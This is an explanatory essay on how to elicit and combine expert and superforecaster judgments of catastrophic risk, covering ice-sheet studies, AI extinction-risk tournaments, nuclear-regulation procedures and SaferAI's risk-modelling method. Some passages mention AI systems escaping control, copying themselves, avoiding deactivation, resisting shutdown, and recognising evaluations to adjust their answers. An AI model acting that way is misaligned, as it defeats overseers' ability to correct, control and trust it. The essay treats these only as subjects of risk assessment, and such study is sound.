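Glaciologists can measure how much ice Greenland and Antarctica are losing now, but their models do not reliably show how fast the ice sheets could shrink. One uncertain process is marine ice cliff instability, in which tall cliffs of ice at the sea's edge might collapse one after another. Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist, and Willy Aspinall, who had used Cooke's method to assess volcanoes, published an elicitation on the ice sheets in 2013.

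The ice-sheet panel in Colson and Cooke's data has ten specialists and 11 seed questions. Performance weights scored 0.62 on those questions, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. The best specialist alone also scored 0.62, which suggests that this person received all the weight. But in the out-of-sample test, performance weights scored about 12% lower than equal weights. For this panel, the evidence favours the simple average over one specialist's judgment.

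Bamber and Aspinall repeated the exercise with Cooke, Oppenheimer and others in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). The panel gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres to sea level by 2200 if the world warmed by 5 °C. With high emissions, a total rise of more than two metres by 2100 was within the panel's 90% range, so the panel gave it at least a 5% chance. Bamber and colleagues advise coastal planners not to rule it out. Allowing for links between the processes, so that rapid loss in one place makes it more likely in another, raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

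A planner deciding the height of a sea wall needs this upper end more than a best guess, and a careless way of combining the answers can remove it. Some analysts average the specialists' percentiles, for example by taking the mean of all their 95% values. This is easier than averaging the full distributions, but it produces ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke report that estimates combined this way failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies. Averaging the distributions preserves more of one specialist's concern about a collapse that the others consider unlikely.

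### Seed questions for an unprecedented catastrophe

Cooke's method suits the ice sheets fairly well, because the seed questions and the real question concern the same kind of quantity. His example of an ideal subject is how poisonous a new substance is to people, which scientists could measure in principle but not in practice. For an AI system that escapes its makers' control, the data include no such closely related quantities to use in seed questions. The system's effects would also depend on how people behave, and Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes of that kind.

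Another problem is that seed questions, like forecasting scores, can't test an estimate of one in 1,000. Ten seed questions can show whether a specialist's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, but a specialist could earn a perfect score and still be wrong about the catastrophe's probability by a factor of 100.

Short-run forecasts do not settle whose estimates of catastrophic risk should count more. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that past accuracy became the best predictor of future accuracy as results accumulated, but its questions were geopolitical and resolved within months. Weighting the 2022 tournament's participants by their short-run accuracy would probably have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk very little, because accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were.

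Seed questions can still expose poor judgment. Lorenz and Fritz test language models' estimates of quantities nobody can observe by checking the models' accuracy on related questions with known answers. They treat this accuracy as a necessary condition, so failing counts heavily against an estimator even though passing proves little. They also test whether estimates move in the right direction when the estimator receives relevant evidence. An assessor could do the same with people by giving half of a panel an extra fact and comparing the two halves' estimates.

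Cooke's weights are more useful for the individual parts of a risk model. An assessor can find seed questions on how long vaccine trials take, how often laboratory workers infect themselves or how many novices can complete a procedure. The virologists who overestimated the novices in Active Site's trial might have received little weight on novices' performance but could still deserve a great deal on how a virus spreads. The assessor can then combine the parts in a model instead of asking the highest scorer for the probability of the whole catastrophe.

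### When to report more than one number

Pooling works best when panellists understand a risk in roughly the same way and their errors differ. It is less useful when their estimates form separate clusters. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. The average of the two medians is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%, but either figure would hide how far apart the groups are.

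A combined median also depends on how many people from each group take part. With 90 superforecasters and 30 AI specialists, it would probably be close to the superforecasters' median, and adding 100 more specialists would raise it even if no one had learned anything new about AI. When the groups disagree, the assessor should report each group's estimate and publish the individual answers, so that readers can see whether the groups overlap.

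A decision-maker who needs one number can choose the weights openly. If w is the probability that the specialists' figure of 3% is right, and 1 − w is the probability that the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is right, the combined risk is 3% × w + 0.38% × (1 − w). Someone who would pay for a safeguard only if the risk were above 1% should buy it if w is more than about 24%, so they can decide without settling which group is right.

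## When specialists and forecasters still disagree

To choose that weight, a decision-maker needs to know why the groups differ. The specialists' higher figure deserves more weight if they know something about AI that superforecasters have missed, and less if people who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Researchers have twice brought the two groups together to debate the question, and both times the estimates hardly changed.

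### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Its organisers wanted participants to persuade one another as well as to be accurate, so participants forecast in four stages: alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's forecasts and reasons.

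Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that participants could win prizes for well-argued explanations, and that for questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' forecasts.

| Median forecast in 2022 for events by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
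| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In the table, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The specialists' AI figures come from about 30 people. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

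Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of where the groups disagreed. For AI, the result is 25% for specialists and 18% for superforecasters. The groups therefore roughly agreed on how often an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, and disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4%), but they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only about a fiftieth of that.

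The groups also disagreed less about the distant future than the near future. The specialists' estimate of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, seven times for 2050 and less than six times for 2100. This suggests that they disagreed partly about timing. A survey after the tournament tested this by having participants estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully or to transform the world as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the medians fell only from about nine to six, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a modest part of the gap.

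*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, although it offered money for persuading others. Some participants who commented on the post blamed the format. They had argued in written threads, sometimes waited more than a week for a reply, and struggled with notes that others had written in a hurry. One wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

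In both groups, participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists, though there were only five specialists. This seems to support the lower estimates, but Hadshar gives a good reason for caution. The groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists, and the superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another, so the score may partly measure how well people know their colleagues.

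### A second attempt in 2023

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute therefore organised a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they chose the 22 participants.

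The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups does not show how common either view is.

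The sceptics worked on the project for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments probably does not explain the disagreement.

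| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Here "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the news that spring seems to have influenced them more than the sceptics did.

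### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and what their estimate of the long-run risk would be if it were.

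The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

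| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR found the abilities, the gap between the two would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance that METR would find them, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best crux in the project would therefore narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point on average.

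Someone with a low estimate can't think a crux is likely to raise it much. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to being at 1% or higher in 2030. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would.

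The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own risk estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all in response. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters as a group would raise their estimate of the risk to 5% or more. In effect, each side would listen to people who reason as it does. Both groups were indifferent to some popular topics, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year or whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems.

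Events before 2030 could still explain the disagreement. The organisers asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move people. The answers were also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters in a row, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the organisers asked again and recommended an hour. The group had gone from treating the disasters as a bad sign to treating them as a good one. Its members had also expected most policy changes to have little effect on their estimates, yet three lowered theirs because of the political response that spring.

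### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that important jobs would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy what it had built.

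At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These were human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
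| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Each entry is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Over the whole period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group 40%. Nobody can forecast the year 3023, and a wider definition of a bad outcome makes agreement easier. Still, the table shows that most of the sceptics did not think AI was harmless. They expected the end of humanity less often than the concerned group did, and they expected trouble to come later, which gives people more time to respond.

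The remaining disagreement was about how to reason about events without precedent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed on whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

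The two sides then used the same arithmetic to reach opposite conclusions. A sceptic lists the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A worried researcher lists what must all go right for humanity to survive, so the same numbers give about a 3% chance of survival. They disagree about what happens by default, and discussing the individual steps further will not settle that. Both results are probably too extreme, because the steps are unlikely to be independent.

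### Which cruxes have later events answered?

Most of the 37 questions run until 2030. Seven of them, including the one about superforecasters' opinions, depend on a survey, a comparison or an economic figure for that year, so they can't be settled earlier. An evaluator could resolve the METR question as yes at any time, but it can't resolve as no until the end of 2030. A no would do the most to bring the groups together.

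The clearest movement has been on the question of whether an AI system in 2030 would forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. By July 2026 several AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, although Good Judgment disputes the comparison. A yes now looks more likely than either group thought, but it would do little to narrow the disagreement, because the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

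Progress on long tasks is relevant to the METR question but does not settle it. METR also measures the longest software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May 2026, and that the model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. A system that can complete longer tasks is better placed to copy itself and obtain resources, but the crux requires an evaluator to conclude that it can do both and can also avoid deactivation.

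The question on regulation was whether the American government would adopt at least five of twelve policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed, which included controls on exporting the most advanced models. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a partial step towards one of the twelve.

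If one of these questions resolves, the institute should ask the same 22 people for new estimates. Their 2023 predictions of how they would react are weak evidence of how they will react, as the change from 37% to 17% after more thought shows.

### What both groups forecast in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives a more recent comparison with a much larger and broader sample. Superforecasters answer the same questions as its experts, who include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. One survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI under a strict definition. To qualify, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A second survey, from 19 May to 10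 June, covered major risks, and its results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question (2026) | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year when AI first completes software tasks of 8 hours or more with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
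| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Chance of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

The AGI question is again about other panellists' opinions rather than the event. The second row also applies only if the panel comes to agree. Combining the two rows gives an expert forecast of roughly 40% for such agreement by 2050.

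On these questions the old pattern has disappeared or even reversed. In 2022, superforecasters expected less from AI than specialists did. They now expect AI to complete long software tasks slightly sooner than specialists do, and think a serious AI accident or attack is slightly more likely. Superforecasters have also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 more than specialists have. On a ten-point scale of historical importance, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10, their average rose by 0.39 in the nine months after the panel was first asked in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.20 for specialists. METR added the Mythos result while the spring survey was still open, and that result was already close to both groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

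Specialists and forecasters who agree about a disaster that kills 50 people may still disagree about one that kills 800 million. The panel defined catastrophe by the same threshold as the 2022 tournament and asked people to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's headline figures are the experts' medians.

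| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe, experts' median | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Forecasters on both sides said the difference arises because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one could kill hundreds of millions of people.

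Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI has become far more capable since then, so it would be odd if specialists as a whole had become less worried. The estimates more likely differ because the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel recruited different experts. The comparison can't prove this, because opinions may have changed as well, but it shows how much specialists' estimates can depend on who counts as a specialist.

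### Why the gap persists

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why the tournament's participants kept disagreeing. If participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, four months of shared arguments should have brought them closer. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely the further off an embarrassing result would be. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how much long-run risk other people saw.

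This evidence fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Somebody who sincerely believes that AI will be manageable until about 2040 and deadly afterward will also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People often overestimate how many others agree with them, and they can do so even when their own view is right. Their explanation should also apply to both sides. A superforecaster who expects the world to carry on as usual is equally safe from contradiction before 2100, and has more chances to feel confirmed before then.

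More direct evidence suggests that worried people select themselves into risk research, or at least into studies of it. About 42% of the specialists in the tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the specialists then dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most committed. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which knowledge of neural networks should not explain. The specialists' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. Such similar ratios in two unrelated fields suggest that part of the gap over AI comes from a general difference between the groups rather than from technical knowledge of AI.

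Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts complicates this account. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least familiar with such safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case many AI researchers are calm because they have not looked into the matter. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the arguments. A single survey cannot show which came first. The 2023 collaboration is a partial test, since its sceptics studied these ideas for weeks and their median risk estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. But the organisers had chosen them for arguing well against a high risk, so AI researchers who have never met the arguments might respond differently.

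Specialists may also have an incentive to exaggerate risks. A field can attract more money and status when its subject looks dangerous, and a researcher who decided that AI was safe might have to find another job. This is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. The results for nuclear weapons are consistent with specialists exaggerating, but also with worried people becoming specialists. Six of the 11 people in the concerned group lowered their estimates within two months, which counts against the idea that incentives keep estimates high. Experts who build AI systems have the opposite incentive, because they benefit if people think those systems are safe. Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, which they earned largely by not expecting dramatic events.

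The superforecasters' supposed weakness, that they rely on base rates and know too little about the technology, probably explains some of their original disagreement with experts. They underestimated AI progress in 2022, and a sceptic in the 2023 project admitted to working "completely outside of my area of expertise" on a question about computing costs. This weakness explains less of the remaining disagreement, because superforecasters in 2026 expect AGI about as soon as experts do, and because the two groups in 2022 still differed by a factor of six when they assumed that AGI had arrived. Machine-learning research does not supply the base rates that matter now, which concern what happens after a powerful technology appears.

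Different readings of the question seem to matter least for the main estimates. If the groups had differed only because the sceptics expected a few people to survive in remote places, the gap should have nearly closed when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity. It narrowed, but the sceptics' median was still 1% and the worried group's was 32%. Reading matters more for the cruxes. When asked "Will an AI resist being shut down?", a sceptic thinks of a harmless technicality and a worried person thinks of a fight with a government, so they may answer differently even if they agree about what will actually happen. Participants also disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean for the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would not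 change their estimate.

Selection and different starting points are the best-supported explanations for the disagreement, but neither shows which group is right. People may become AI safety researchers because they worry about AI, and they may worry because they noticed the danger before others did.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

An assessor whose own panel splits can work through the possible sources in order, starting with the cheapest to check.

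The assessor first checks the question's wording by asking each side to describe an event that would just count as the catastrophe and one that would just fall short. The assessor then changes one part of the question at a time, such as the death toll or the date, and asks again. In the 2023 project, most of the gap between the two sides remained when the death toll changed. Nearly all of it disappeared when the question covered a thousand years and included lesser harms, which showed the organisers that timing and severity mattered.

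One side may also know a fact the other does not. The assessor can ask both sides to estimate observable quantities, such as how long a task AI systems can now complete, and then look up the actual figures. Each side should also summarise the other's case until the other accepts the summary. If estimates change after this, the assessor should repeat the exchange until they stop changing. If a wide gap remains, as it did in both of the institute's projects, more reading is unlikely to close it.

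If both sides agree on the facts, the assessor can compare their models by asking each to estimate the same chain of conditional probabilities. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Specialist | Forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| People lose control of it, if it arrives | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| A catastrophe follows, if they lose control | 40% | 10% | 4 |
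| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 10.8% | 0.45% | 24 |

The specialist's total is 24 times the forecaster's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 6 on losing control of AI and a factor of 4 on what follows, so arguing about when AI will arrive would waste the panel's time. Adopting the specialist's figure for losing control would raise the forecaster's total to 2.7%, while adopting only the figure for what follows would raise it to 1.8%. The panel should therefore discuss control first, and call in people who have tested whether AI systems obey their operators.

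Specialists and forecasters sometimes agree about what the evidence means but still reach very different estimates, because they started from different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing it. Suppose both accept that a set of test results multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Someone who started at 0.01% moves to about 0.1%, while someone who started at 3% moves to about 24%. To detect this, the assessor asks each person how much a particular result would multiply the odds, what probability they would have given without any such results, and which past cases they had in mind. One may cite new technologies that people wrongly feared, while the other cites species that met a more intelligent competitor. The assessor can then ask historians and biologists how well each comparison holds, and record how much the final estimate depends on the choice of comparison.

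## Dividing the work and using the result

The experts assessing a risk can all answer the same question, as in the 2022 tournament, or each kind of expert can have a separate job. American nuclear regulators moved towards separate jobs after two large studies of the same earthquake hazard gave conflicting results, and AI risk researchers have begun to borrow the regulators' methods.

### The case for combining

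Assessing the risk of a catastrophe requires both a mechanism and a probability, and neither technical experts nor forecasters reliably supply both. A grid engineer knows that a failed transformer can overload its neighbours but may have no practice in estimating whether this happens once in 50 years or once in 5,000. A superforecaster has practice in estimating probabilities but may not know that transformers can fail this way.

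Combining the two groups' answers also helps if the groups make different mistakes. When their errors are equally large and unrelated, the average of their answers has half the squared error of either group alone. When the errors have a correlation of r, the average has (1 + r) ÷ 2 of the squared error, so averaging removes only 5% of it if r is 0.9.

The results so far suggest that the errors of superforecasters and specialists are often highly correlated. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters and virologists later both overestimated the novices in Active Site's trial. When both groups err in the same direction, the average of their forecasts can be more accurate than the worse group's forecast but not the better group's. Averaging is still useful, because an assessor rarely knows beforehand which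 group will be more accurate.

Having judgment researchers and technical experts check each other's work is more promising than averaging their estimates, because a check can remove a mistake completely. A judgment researcher may notice that the probabilities a panel gave for three routes to an outbreak add up to more than the total probability it gave for an outbreak. A virologist may notice that half the accidents in a forecaster's reference class happened before laboratories had modern safety cabinets. Both can correct these mistakes without having a better estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

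### The case against

People who know little about a subject can dilute the knowledge of those who do. Suppose one engineer on a panel of ten has seen tests in which a relay failed in 20% of emergencies, and the other nine panellists guess 1%. The average is about 3% and the median is 1%, so the organisers would have done better to ask only the engineer.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing experts with substantive knowledge of the quantity being estimated over those with training in probability and statistics. It also reports little empirical evidence for almost any choice of elicitation method, so the recommendation is closer to a sensible convention than a tested result.

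The order in which people answer can limit the damage. In *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of what health spending achieves, clinical experts first gave judgments about their own disease areas. Policy experts, whom the researchers did not expect to know the medicine, gave theirs only after considering the clinicians' answers. A generalist can still depart from the specialists' figure, but does so knowing what they said.

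Shared assumptions are harder to deal with. If every panellist takes it for granted that operators can switch an AI system off, averaging their answers won't account for the chance that operators can't. Adding panellists from a second profession helps only if they doubt the assumption.

A careful procedure can also make guesses look like measurements. A computer can draw 100,000 samples from five guesses and plot a smooth curve, and readers may trust the curve more than they would the guesses. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combined data from 16 elicitations, in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. It calls overconfidence a persistent problem in such work and warns that the choice of experts and the survey design may bias the results.

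Most of these objections apply to putting everyone in one pool. They are weaker when specialists make the technical judgments and other people question them, which is roughly how nuclear regulators came to organise the work.

### Separate jobs in nuclear regulation

The NRC's 1990 risk assessment of five nuclear plants (NUREG-1150) needed probabilities for things nobody had measured, such as how much pressure a containment building would withstand after a core melt. After critics objected to how the team had collected expert opinion for a 1987 draft, the team adopted a more formal procedure. Analysts trained in probability taught the technical specialists about common biases and how to express uncertainty. The specialists then studied the issues, prepared their own analyses and discussed them with one another. Finally, an analyst interviewed each specialist privately to get their probabilities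 and reasons, and the team averaged the probabilities with equal weights.

The specialists supplied the numbers, and the analysts controlled how they did so. This kept generalists from diluting the technical knowledge. But when every specialist's answer gets equal weight, nobody has to decide whether an unusual one reflects a respectable theory or a misunderstanding.

Earthquake studies had already shown how much that can matter. In the 1980s, two major studies used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Experts within each study differed widely, and so did the two studies' average results. In the mid-1990s the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure, now known by the committee's initials. The NRC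 published the current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, in 2018.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Provides data and explains its limits, without arguing for a conclusion |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular theory or model and answers challenges to it |
| Technical integrators | Weigh the data and rival models, and build the probability distribution |
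| Hazard analyst | Calculates the hazard from the integrators' models |
| Peer review panel | Follows the study from the start and checks both the science and the procedure |

A geologist who has spent a career on one theory of a fault can argue for it as a proponent, but the integrators decide how much weight it gets. They aim to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations" rather than average the attendees' views, so a sound theory does not lose weight because only one of its supporters could come to the meeting.

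Studies come in four levels of increasing cost and complexity. At Level 3, participants hold three workshops: the first to identify the important issues and available data, the second to debate alternative models, and the third to examine how the integrators' preliminary models affect the hazard estimate. At Level 4, several experts or teams evaluate the evidence separately, and a facilitator who also understands the science combines their work. The original 1997 guidance concentrated on Level 4. Since then, the NRC has developed the rules for Level 3 and added guidance for the simpler levels.

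Teams have used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and an NRC version for floods keeps the roles of resource expert, proponent and reviewer. This shows that the division of labour is practical, but not that the estimates are accurate, because once-in-10,000-years earthquakes are too rare to check them against. Earthquake specialists have seismograph records and competing physical models to weigh, while integrators in a study of AI takeover would have much less material to work with.

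Separating the roles also fails if managers can discard the technical judgment. Price describes the night before *Challenger*'s last flight in 1986, when Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. Price thinks good institutions should prevent this, just as hospital managers should not be able to override senior doctors on critical care. A manager who rejects a technical estimate should at least have to put the rejection and the reasons in writing.

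### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, divides the work in a similar way for risks from AI systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps, developed mainly on cyberattacks.

The team first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The example taxonomies give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team removes implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking a well-guarded military target, and favours scenarios with historical precedents. It also includes some in which AI could make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often or let them do something previously impossible. Murray and colleagues concede that this selection favours familiar attacks, but consider the bias tolerable for a forecast covering the next 12 months.

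They then break each scenario into four factors: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They also break down the chance of success by the steps of the attack, much as in a fault tree. The table uses invented figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 20 | 30 |
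| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $18 million |

Expected damage rises ninefold, even though no factor more than doubles. A study that measured only whether AI improves an attacker's skill would miss most of the increase.

The third step is to estimate the "without AI" column from incident reports and past frequencies, and have a specialist review the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. Few assessors run such a test, and more should. However, one reviewer catching three planted errors is weak evidence that others would catch subtler ones.

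Next, the team looks for measurable signs of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The tasks must resemble the steps of the attack, and the best systems must still fail many of them, since a test that every system passes can't be used to compare them.

In the fifth step, specialists estimate how AI changes each factor. For example, the team might tell them the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, and they estimate the chance that a criminal group with that system could write a particular kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives the team a curve relating test scores to risk. The panel follows the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters join the discussion to question the specialists' reasoning. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both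 AI and cybersecurity.

Finally, the team fits a probability distribution to each answer and runs a simulation that combines thousands of possible values. Each run takes all its values from one expert. If runs mixed values from different experts, one expert's pessimism about success rates would often cancel another's optimism about damage, and the range of results would be too narrow.

The team also tried language models in place of human specialists, giving one model five profiles, such as an active "red team" hacker. The model's estimates based on two tests of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the assessors are studying, and that more capable systems may recognise an evaluation and adjust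 their answers.

The method's biggest gap, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge, is that it omits routes to harm that nobody has modelled. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term for such routes, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. The simulation also covers uncertainty about average damage rather than the full range of possible damage, so it probably understates rare, enormous losses. It doesn't account for the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. All three choices tend to make the result too low.

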